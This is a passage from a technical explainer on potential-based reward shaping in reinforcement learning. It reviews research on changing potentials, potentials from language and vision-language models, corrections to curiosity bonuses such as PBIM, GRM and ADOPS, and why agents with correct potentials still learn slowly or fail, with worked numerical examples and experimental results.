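which is the true action value Q, plus F, minus 27. The result depends on which potentials the program refreshes:

| Treatment of the stored move | Shaping reward F | Learning target |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both old potentials | 8 | Q − 19 |
| Refresh only the potential of s' | 17 | Q − 10 |
| Refresh both potentials | 23 | Q − 4 |

If the agent has just tried another action in s, the target for that action is its true value minus 4. The comparison with the stored action is fair only if the program refreshes the potentials of both s and s'. If it refreshes only the potential of s', the stored action looks 6 points worse than it is. If it refreshes neither, the stored action looks 15 points worse.

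Bahrpeyma singles out refreshing only the arrival term, because this breaks the telescoping sum and no version of the theorem covers it. If the program refreshes both terms, the learner faces an ordinary fixed-potential problem, and the 1999 theorem applies until the potential changes again. Each change creates a new problem with the same best policies but different values. The 2012 theorem doesn't cover this situation either, because the refreshed rewards are no longer the ones the agent would have received at the time. Neither theorem establishes whether a learner can keep up with such a series of problems.

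### The agent's own estimates as a potential

The optimal value function would make an excellent potential, but it is unknown before training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's current estimate of it. A state's potential is the highest action value the agent currently assigns there, multiplied by a number η that the designer chooses. The change requires one line of code. Whenever the program learns from a stored move, it uses the current network to compute the potentials of the states before and after that move.

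For a learner that keeps a table and updates it exactly, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the values converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The final action values are

Q(s, a) − η/(1 + η) × V(s)

where Q and V are the optimal values of the original task. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the best policy is unchanged. This is a real guarantee for the original task, even though the potential depends on the learner, because the potential itself settles down.

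With γ = 0.99, however, the upper limit on η is about 0.005. The experiments on Atari games used values from 0.5 to 10, and the best results came at about 2, which is about 400 times the limit.

For a state one step from a goal worth 1, an exact update replaces the estimate Q with 1 − ηQ. With η = 2, the estimates are 0, 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, with ever larger swings. But if the learner moves only a tenth of the way toward each new target, the estimate settles at 1/3, as the formula predicts. Neural networks also learn in small steps, which could explain why large values of η worked in practice. This example is not a proof for networks, and Adamczyk and colleagues don't offer one.

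The agents trained on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. The score improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. These counts use the best of six values of η for each game, chosen after seeing the results, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that for a simple learner of state values, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing all rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples and rewards shrink to a third of their size. They note that this equivalence is only a rough guide for the Atari agents, which use a different update.

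A potential based on the agent's own value estimates adds no information beyond what the agent has already discovered. Until the agent first finds a reward, those estimates contain no useful information about where to go. If the task reward favors an exploit, the estimates will rise along the path to it, so the potential will guide the agent there.

### Potentials from pretrained models

A model trained on images and text from elsewhere can supply information that the agent lacks. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision-language model two camera images of a robot at work and a goal such as "Open a drawer", and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns from these answers to score each image. The potential is this score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps it below the reward of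 1 for reaching the goal. At terminal states, the potential is zero.

The models were small, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and their answers were poor. Across seven simulated tasks, they were right in 48% to 75% of comparisons. Always choosing the image in the same position would score 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

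With five runs per task, agents with the learned potential still did better than agents with only the task reward, although the advantage was slight in the two tasks where the model did no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned score directly to the reward. This worked about as well in two tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning a good policy. Using the score as a potential therefore had practical value, because it greatly reduced the lasting damage that the same unreliable model did as a bonus.

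Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. Even when all the judge's answers were wrong, the agents eventually learned to open the door, and over 20 runs they did better than agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that the wrong potential at least made the agents explore more.

They cite the 2012 theorem for the guarantee. But their program recomputes all the shaping rewards in the replay buffer whenever the potential changes, so the agent faces the series of fixed-potential problems that Bahrpeyma describes. Each problem has the correct optimal policies, but nobody has proved that the agent will find them while the potential keeps changing. They acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder convergence. Their experiments are good evidence that the method tolerates bad labels on these tasks, but don't establish the guarantee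 in general.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to break a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then opening a door, and to score from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal. They give a proof that the best policies remain the best however wrong the scores are, and they check it on a three-state task with four different potentials.

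The potential's benefit has not yet been tested. The only training experiment ran without shaping, because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks. The agent that received subgoals but no shaping succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, against 28.1% for an ordinary agent, but the difference means little with three short runs each. The agent with subgoals never advanced past its first one, because the program that checked for completion did not recognize the language model's wording.

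The proof also has a gap. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal in both terms. Suppose the agent picks up the key. The program credits it with γ times the score for "pick up the key", which is now 1. Then the subgoal changes to "open the door", for which the score is 0, and on the next step the program subtracts that 0 instead of the 1. The agent keeps the bonus, just as it did when the program looked up state b again after changing its potential.

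This can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.9, the constant is 1, and the agent is two steps from a goal worth 1. Going straight there earns 0.9. Spending two extra steps on an unnecessary subgoal lowers the task reward to 0.729, but if the agent completes the subgoal on its first step, it also keeps a bonus of 0.9, for a total of 1.629. Unnecessary subgoals are a realistic worry, since Hounwanou and colleagues found an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan that matched nothing in a plan written by hand.

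The three-state check could not have revealed this, because nothing in it switches subgoals. Its results also show that the terminal state had a nonzero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported value of the starting state is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71. With a potential of zero at the end, it would be −0.1. None of the four potentials happened to change the best policy, but a terminal potential of −20, with zero elsewhere, would have given the agent a reason never to finish.

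Both gaps are easy to close. Bahrpeyma treats a potential that depends on the current step of a plan as a fixed potential on a larger state, which here consists of the agent's situation and its subgoal. The arrival term must then use the new subgoal g':

F = γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g)

When the agent picks up the key, the program now credits the agent with the score for opening the door, then subtracts the same score on the next step. With zero potential at the end of the episode, the sum telescopes again. The detour is then worth 0.729, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the goal.

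## Can bonuses for curiosity and novelty be made safe?

A designer needs some idea of which states are promising to write a potential. Without that knowledge, researchers often reward the agent for exploring. An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus computed from the agent's own experience, such as how rarely it has visited a place, so the same formula works in many tasks. These bonuses have helped agents in games where random play almost never scores, but they also create new exploits.

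### Novelty, surprise and the television

The simplest intrinsic reward counts visits:

F = α / n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the current visit, and α sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns a bonus of α, the second α/2, and the third α/3. In a game played from camera images, two states are rarely identical, so many programs use prediction error instead. A network learns to predict what the agent will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. As the network trains on the agent's experience, familiar places become predictable and no longer earn a bonus.

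A bonus for prediction error works badly if something in the environment always remains unpredictable. Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 by putting a television with random images into a simulated maze, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recounts. No amount of training helps the network predict a random image, so the bonus never fades and the agent stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. Reversing the sign of the bonus doesn't help in general, because an agent rewarded for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall.

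Burda and colleagues also devised a more robust bonus, random network distillation (RND). Its network predicts features of the current observation rather than the next one, so a television that flips between a few preset images soon becomes familiar. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that a television with an endless supply of new images could still keep the agent watching forever.

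None of these bonuses is potential-based. The same move earns a different bonus the first time and the tenth, so no function of the state alone can produce the bonus. Adding visit counts to the state would remove that obstacle, but the bonus would still reward every visit and never subtract anything later. An agent can therefore collect extra reward by going in circles or standing still.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* calculates when an agent gains reward by standing still. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the agent has been on its current tile n times. Waiting t steps lowers the discounted value of the goal by at most 1 − γᵗ and earns the agent t more visit bonuses, starting with α/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, waiting one step lowers the goal's value by at most 0.005. The first wait on a new tile earns 0.0125 and the second earns 0.0083, so by this measure the agent should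 wait on every tile it crosses. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, a wait loses up to 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so the same type of bonus is harmless.

### Charging the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a repair that works for almost any such bonus. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program takes them all back. If the steps are numbered from 0 to N − 1, the shaping reward on the last step is

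−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting between the bonus and its later subtraction, so the discounted total is zero in every episode.

This *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM) has a potential, but nobody has to calculate it. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onward. Then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is a difference of potentials with Φ_t = −U_t. Any stream of rewards has this form until the episode ends, so only the last step needs correcting.

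The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Whatever the agent does next, any bonus it earns from now on will later be subtracted. The amount still to be subtracted for past bonuses is the same for every action it could take now. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors meet the second assumption, but *empowerment*, which rewards states where the agent's future actions have a lot of influence, generally doesn't.

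*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the idea to repayment at any time, under the name *generalized reward matching*, or GRM. The corrected bonus is

F'_t = F_t − Σ m(t, i) × F_i / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before the bonus itself. PBIM sets every share to 1 on the last step. The experiments also tried a fixed delay of D steps, with anything still owed falling due at the end. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies.

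As an example, suppose an agent stands in front of a noisy television, next to an exit worth 1 that ends the episode. Each step of watching pays a bonus of 0.9, leaving pays no bonus, and γ is 0.9. The agent watches for three steps and then leaves:

| Step | Raw bonus | PBIM | GRM with D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Watch | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Watch | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Leave | 0 | −3.35 | −1 |
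| Return, including the exit | 3.17 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Leaving at once has a return of 1 in every column. With the raw bonus, the agent does better by watching. With either correction, watching for three steps has a return of 0.73, which is just the discounted value of the exit.

PBIM's large final penalty can mislead an agent early in training. If bonuses are always positive and the penalty always comes at the end, the agent first learns that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad. In an exploration problem, those are often the places it should visit. The normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the adjusted bonuses and the final penalty are about zero on average.

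### Results on small grids

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees only part of the grid, and an episode stops after 640 steps. The follow-up paper added GRM. These are the results with a visit bonus of α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which dawdling pays most:

| Bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Steps to the goal afterward |
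|---|---|---|
| None | never converged | 635 |
| Raw visit bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | never converged | 635 |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The agent needed a bonus to learn the task at all, but with the raw bonus it took about 25 more steps than necessary to reach the goal. GRM removed nearly all of the extra steps, while normalized PBIM removed less than half, even though the fast policy is optimal under PBIM. The paper suggests that a penalty that comes so long after the bonus can mislead the agent for too long.

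In the setting where agents gain nothing by delaying, all eight finished within 1.5 steps of one another. The raw bonus did no real harm there and halved the training time. These comparisons are probably less precise than they look, since each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel workers.

The researchers also gave agents a bonus designed to be useless. The task was to walk 13 steps along a cliff edge, which an ordinary agent learned in about 500 episodes. The researchers scaled up an RND bonus by a factor of 1,000 and made its network learn so slowly that the bonus would not fade. In the 2024 paper, agents with the raw bonus never reached the goal. In the follow-up, agents with the raw bonus caught up after about 4,000 episodes. In its final tests, only the agents without a bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 took the shortest route in all ten runs.

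### Where repayment breaks down

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to get past many hazards before it scores at all, is a standard test for exploration bonuses. RND does comparatively well on it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) tested the existing corrections on the game and found that none did as well as the raw RND bonus.

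PBIM never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonuses was 0.99, so a bonus from the first step can enter the final reward multiplied by 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 10¹⁹. On the key-and-door grid, the largest such factor was about 600. The researchers observed final rewards of this size, and the agent almost immediately settled on standing still. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but these huge final rewards almost certainly caused the failure.

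A shorter delay avoids the explosion, and D = 1 worked best of the delays tested. But over ten runs each, both versions of GRM with D = 1 still scored significantly lower than raw RND (p = 0.009 with normalization and p = 0.031 without).

The television example suggests why. When the correction subtracts each bonus, divided by γ, one step later, the agent gains by entering a novel area and then loses a little on each step it spends there. If the raw bonus stays at F, the corrected bonus is −F(1 − γ)/γ, so the loss is greatest where novelty is greatest. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* uses this calculation to explain why un-normalized GRM with D = 1 learned poorly on the grid at high discount factors.

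The length of the delay is therefore a trade-off. Forbes and colleagues argued in 2024 that subtracting the bonus late is useful because it makes it hard for the agent to learn that the bonus adds nothing in the long run. A bonus that is later subtracted in full can guide the agent only while its value estimates are wrong. Once the agent has learned to expect the subtraction, the bonus gives it no reason to explore, even if it hasn't found the task reward yet.

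The 2025 study also tested PIES, which Forbes and colleagues adapted to scale the RND bonus down to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the bonus well into training.

### Correcting only the harmful part

Taking bonuses back later cancels all of them, including those that encourage the right action. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), a 2025 method from Forbes and colleagues, changes a bonus only where the bonus would otherwise alter which action is best.

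The agent keeps two sets of value estimates. Q_E and V_E are the values of an action and a state under the task reward, and V_I is the expected sum of future bonuses. For each move from s to s', the program calculates

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F

It then adds a correction to the bonus F:

- min(0, Ω − ε) if the action is worse than the current policy under the task reward (Q_E < V_E)
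- max(0, Ω) otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. For a bad action, the correction lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse. For a good action, it raises the bonus if other bonuses would otherwise make the action look bad.

Take the television again, and an agent whose current policy is to leave. Leaving is worth 1 and watching for one step is worth 0.9. An agent that leaves collects no bonuses, so V_I is 0, and for watching

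Ω = 1 − 0.9 + 0 − 0 − 0.9 = −0.8

The correction cuts the bonus for watching from 0.9 to just under 0.1, so watching once before leaving is now worth just under 1. This keeps as much of the bonus as possible without making watching the better choice. If leaving also earned a bonus of 0.9 because the agent had never been through the exit, ADOPS would keep that bonus, while PBIM and GRM would cancel it.

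This doesn't contradict the necessity half of the 1999 theorem. In the proof's counterexamples, the task reward is chosen after the bonus is fixed, but ADOPS computes its bonus from the values of the task reward.

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and the bonus may depend on future actions. Its proof assumes exact values for the current policy and a learner that never settles on what the paper calls an *unstable* policy. The television example illustrates the second assumption. If the agent currently watches forever, its future bonuses are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 and its task value is 0. For leaving, Ω is 0 − 1 + 9 = 8, so leaving earns a bonus of 8 plus the exit reward of 1, which only ties with watching. Leaving becomes strictly better once the agent sometimes leaves, so the proof relies on the learner trying small changes to its policy and not stopping at the tie.

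In practice, neural networks estimate the values, and early in training these estimates reflect little of the task reward. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version called ADOPES, which starts with the raw bonus and phases in the correction. A third version did the same with half the usual bonus.

All three versions scored higher on average than raw RND in Montezuma's Revenge, over 20 runs each. Only the difference for ADOPES was statistically significant (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given that three versions were tested. The advantage over PIES was much clearer, with p below 0.0001 for each version. These results are good evidence that a correction can keep the benefit of exploration, and weaker evidence that it improves on the raw bonus. They can't confirm the guarantee itself, which concerns the policy that training would eventually reach with accurate values.

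### Potentials over what the agent has learned

PBIM takes back the whole bonus when the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues object that this doesn't suit a bonus for gathering information, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. They define the potential over the agent's knowledge instead.

Their framework is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP. The agent knows how likely each possible task is, but not which one it faces. A state of the BAMDP consists of the agent's physical state and its entire history h of states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy, because it chooses an action for every possible history. The best algorithm explores exactly as much as is worthwhile for that range of tasks.

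Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state in two. The *value of opportunity* is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet, and the *value of information* is what the agent's experience adds. This split explains why the noisy television misleads a bonus for prediction error. Prediction error is meant to signal valuable information, but the television's images don't help the agent earn more reward, so their value of information is zero.

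The shaping reward has the familiar form, with histories in place of states:

F = γφ(h') − φ(h)

For example, φ(h) could be the number of different states the agent has visited during all of its training.

The exact guarantee applies to *meta-learning*, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks. Only the outer program receives the shaping rewards. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the shaping reward has this form, the best algorithm for the shaped rewards is also the best for the original ones. They also prove that any other form breaks this guarantee for some range of tasks.

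The researchers tested this on a game with two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and ten pulls per game. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. It helped the outer program find a good strategy sooner, and the final strategy was optimal. When the researchers instead gave that number directly as a bonus, the resulting strategy stuck with the first lever that paid out, even when it was the worse lever and kept failing.

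The guarantee is weaker for ordinary learning, where the agent itself receives the shaping rewards. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, a learner that maximizes the shaped return will eventually come and stay within any margin, however small, of the best possible task return. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

The reason is again the term left over at the end of an episode. Since knowledge carries over, the potential doesn't reset to zero. In an episode of 200 steps with γ = 0.99, a policy that raises φ by 1 gains 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, in extra return. Until φ levels off, the agent may prefer a slightly worse policy that teaches it something new. But a bounded potential that never falls can rise by a noticeable amount only a finite number of times, so this advantage eventually disappears.

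The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. Suppose φ has leveled off at 100. Each step then gives a shaping reward of 99 − 100 = −1, and an agent that can end the episode early, even by failing, avoids the remaining penalties. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by adding all the shaping rewards the agent would still have received to the final step's reward.

They compared three uses of the same hint in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag. The hint was the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, and each version had ten runs:

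- As a plain bonus, the distance got the car farther up the slopes early in training, but the final policy avoided the flag to keep collecting the bonus.
- As an ordinary potential, it preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its gains each time it rolled back.
- As a potential based on the greatest distance so far in training, smoothed over time, it helped the car learn to reach the flag sooner without an exploit.

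The third version doesn't penalize the car for rolling back, a maneuver it needs, because rolling back doesn't lower a record. It takes back the bonus for a new record in small amounts on every later step, whatever the car does. This avoids much of the drawback of taking the bonus back quickly, but the guarantee is eventual rather than immediate.

The designer also has to find a measure of knowledge that levels off. Raw prediction error doesn't, because it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with the best accuracy the prediction network has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching random images can't raise indefinitely. They also suggest adding an ordinary potential for unfamiliar-looking states, so that the agent gains a bonus when it enters them and loses it when it leaves.

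## Why do agents with a correct potential still fail to learn?

The theorem of Ng and colleagues concerns which policies are best. Hounwanou and colleagues say that its guarantee covers the end point of learning but not the speed, and they warn that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. An agent whose potential meets every condition of the theorem may therefore still circle, die or stand still for a whole training run. To an observer, this can look just like a reward exploit, but the objective is intact and the remedy is different.

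### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does to *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action values. After each move from s to s', Q-learning changes the entry for the action it took by a fraction α of the error

R + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Now compare two learners with the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose that at some point the second learner's entries are still exactly Φ(s) higher than the first learner's entries Q. Its next error is then

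R + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

which rearranges to

R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

This equals the first learner's error, including the shaping reward. Both tables change by the same amount, so the gap stays at Φ(s) after this move and every later one.

In the corridor robot example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A step right from cell 2 produces an error of 0.12 for both learners. The shaped learner's entry for going right rises from 0 to 0.06, and the other learner's rises from 0.6 to 0.66. A step left from cell 2 produces an error of −0.24, which lowers their entries for going left to −0.12 and 0.48. Both learners now prefer going right by 0.18.

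They also behave identically from then on, provided that their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. Nearly all the usual rules meet this condition, including taking the best action with an occasional random one, but a rule that picks actions in proportion to their raw values does not. Wiewiora concluded that a designer who uses a table should initialize it with the potential and leave the reward alone. Sutton and Barto also recommend putting hints in the initial values.

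The equivalence does not hold for neural networks, which have no table to fill in, so shaping remains useful there. The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, as Müller and Kudenko note.

If a potential is only a first guess, experience will eventually overwrite it, but guesses that are too low tend to last longer. An agent goes to a region it has overvalued and discovers the mistake, but it tends to stay away from a region it has undervalued and never gets the experience that would correct the guess. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks showing that the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low, but only polynomially if they are too high and the environment is deterministic.

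### A perfect potential can fail too

Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential, V*, on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. With this potential, correct moves earn 0 and wrong moves earn less than 0. When they started all the action values at 1 or −1, the agent still had not settled on the route after 100,000 steps. When the values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to become steady.

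The reason lies in the first few updates. If every action value starts at q, then the first time the agent tries an action, its value rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)q. Suppose γ is 0.95. With q = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so even a correct move lowers its own value, and the agent goes on to try everything else. With q = −1, the threshold is −0.05. Near the start, a step in the wrong direction costs only about 0.009, so its value rises too, and the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to try first. The best starting value is just below 0, where only correct moves gain. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its reasoning calls for a negative number.)

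Designers can't easily set the starting values of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add the constant b/(γ − 1) to all non-terminal potentials, which raises the reward for every non-final step by b. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, then

b = (1 − γ)q − r

makes the starting values and the ordinary reward cancel out. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the best route within 250,000 steps.

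When each step gave a reward of -1 instead, agents using the matching shift learned very fast in some of the five runs and not at all in others. For a starting value of 0, this shift lowers all potentials by 20. The potential returns to zero whenever an episode stops, so any ending, including a timeout, brought a shaping reward of about 20. Some agents kept going back to a spot where an earlier episode had timed out.

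The shifts also affected learning in neural networks, in tests with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point per step, it solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked better, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, where the agent gains 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of 0 or less sped up learning, while every positive shift kept performance near zero.

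The spacing of the potentials also matters, because discounting can turn a small rise in a positive potential into a penalty. Müller and Kudenko therefore use 32 to the power of the original potential. If the original rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 steps to the goal, each correct step multiplies the new potential by about 1.075. That is enough to offset the discount factor of 0.95, so every correct step earns a positive shaping reward.

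### Shaping as a baseline

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, the agent finishes an episode and then reinforces each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Because shaping rewards telescope, the return that follows an action in state s changes from G to G − Φ(s), whatever the action was. A number subtracted in this way is called a *baseline*.

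A baseline has no effect on the average update. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The average contribution of Φ(s) is

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. It does affect how much individual updates vary. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions with returns of 5 and 8. Trying the second action raises the agent's preference for it by half its score, and trying the first lowers that preference by half the first action's score:

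| Potential of the state | Update after trying the first action | Update after trying the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | +4 | +0.75 |
| 6.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| −20 | −12.5 | +14 | +0.75 |

With a potential of 6.5, every sample moves the policy in the right direction, but with −20 the agent needs many more samples to find that direction among the noise. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that, in general, potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged but can increase the variance of its estimates.

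Most modern policy-gradient programs already have a baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate the value of each state. They reinforce an action according to its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) points out that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged, because it lowers both Q and V by Φ(s). Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that once the critic has learned V − Φ exactly, the agent's learning signals are the same as without shaping.

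Shaping can therefore help only while the critic is still wrong. The 2015 paper's method, now common, estimates the advantage by adding up the critic's errors over the following steps. Each further step gets less weight, by a factor of γλ, where λ is another number below 1. Suppose the critic has learned nothing and outputs 0 everywhere. For an agent in s₀ that then passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds

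γ(1 − λ) × (Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …) − Φ(s₀)

to the estimated advantage. This is a weighted sum of the potentials ahead, minus the current one. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights fade over about 17 steps. Early in training, then, the agent learns to favor actions that raise the potential within the next 17 steps or so. If the potential rises toward a wall, the agent learns to walk to the wall.

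Gupta, Chandak and colleagues also report experiments in which shaping failed badly, but these provide little evidence about the theorem because the potentials depended on the action as well as the state. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the shaped agents averaged 9 when the potential was higher for the actions of a good policy, and 500 when it was higher for those of a bad one. As with the 2015 method for expert advice, the leftover term is −Φ(s, a), so the agent is penalized most for taking the action with the highest potential.

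### Two potentials on the same grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters when everything else stays the same. They trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the other. A barrier with a single opening lay across the grid. In one task the barrier was a wall, and in the other it was lava, where stepping into it ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode, and the agent had no memory and saw only an area of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

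There were 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for every condition. The researchers registered the conditions, measures and tests of each experiment before running it. Both potentials went from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest path around the barrier. The learning score is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training:

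| Shaping | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views (p = 0.014 and p = 0.010). Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit anywhere, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the narrower view (p = 0.002).

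The unshaped agents' behavior suggests why. On the lava task with the wider view, 61% of their episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps, most failures were timeouts, and at the end of training 88% of the timeouts happened before the agent had crossed the line. These agents had learned to avoid the lava but could not find the opening. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, whereas the straight-line potential rises toward the goal on the far side, wherever the opening is. Agents with the wider view timed out before crossing in 23% of final episodes under the straight-line potential, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential. On the wall task, unshaped agents already did well, so there was little for shaping to improve.

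None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned, and they went in loops in almost every test episode. An episode that timed out brought 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 with the potential based on the same straight-line distance. More training would probably not have helped these agents, because the bonus had changed their objective. An agent that can't find the opening, by contrast, still has the right objective and may succeed with more time or better exploration.

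The researchers had also planned to test whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They found no clear difference, but the margins of error were wide.

### A reward for dying

Shaping made the agents more likely to die early in training. These are the shares of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| Shaping | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.187 |
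| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |
| Straight-line potential, lower next to lava | 0.563 | not tested |
| One-sided bonus | 0.077 | not tested |

The cause is the zero potential at terminal states. The other potentials are negative, so stepping into lava from state s earns a bonus of −Φ(s). When the agent is halfway to the goal in straight-line distance, this bonus is 0.5, while the best possible step toward the goal earns about 0.12.

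Over a whole episode, an agent earns less by dying in lava than by reaching the goal. Both endings give a discounted shaping total of 1, but only the goal also gives the task reward. However, an agent that steps into lava gets the rest of the shaping reward at once, while one that walks to the goal gets it in small amounts over many steps, and an agent early in training rarely finishes the walk. The straight-line potential probably caused the most deaths because it also led agents to the edge of the lava.

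Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep the agent away from the lava by lowering the potential next to it by 0.118, but neither the learning score nor the number of deaths changed much. The agent loses 0.118 when it approaches the lava but gets it back under the terminal rule if it steps in, so the reward for dying halfway rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The reduction may also discourage the agent from using the opening, which has lava beside it.

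These deaths only waste training time in a simulator, but they could destroy a physical robot long before it reached the optimal policy preserved under the theorem.

### Loops without a known cause

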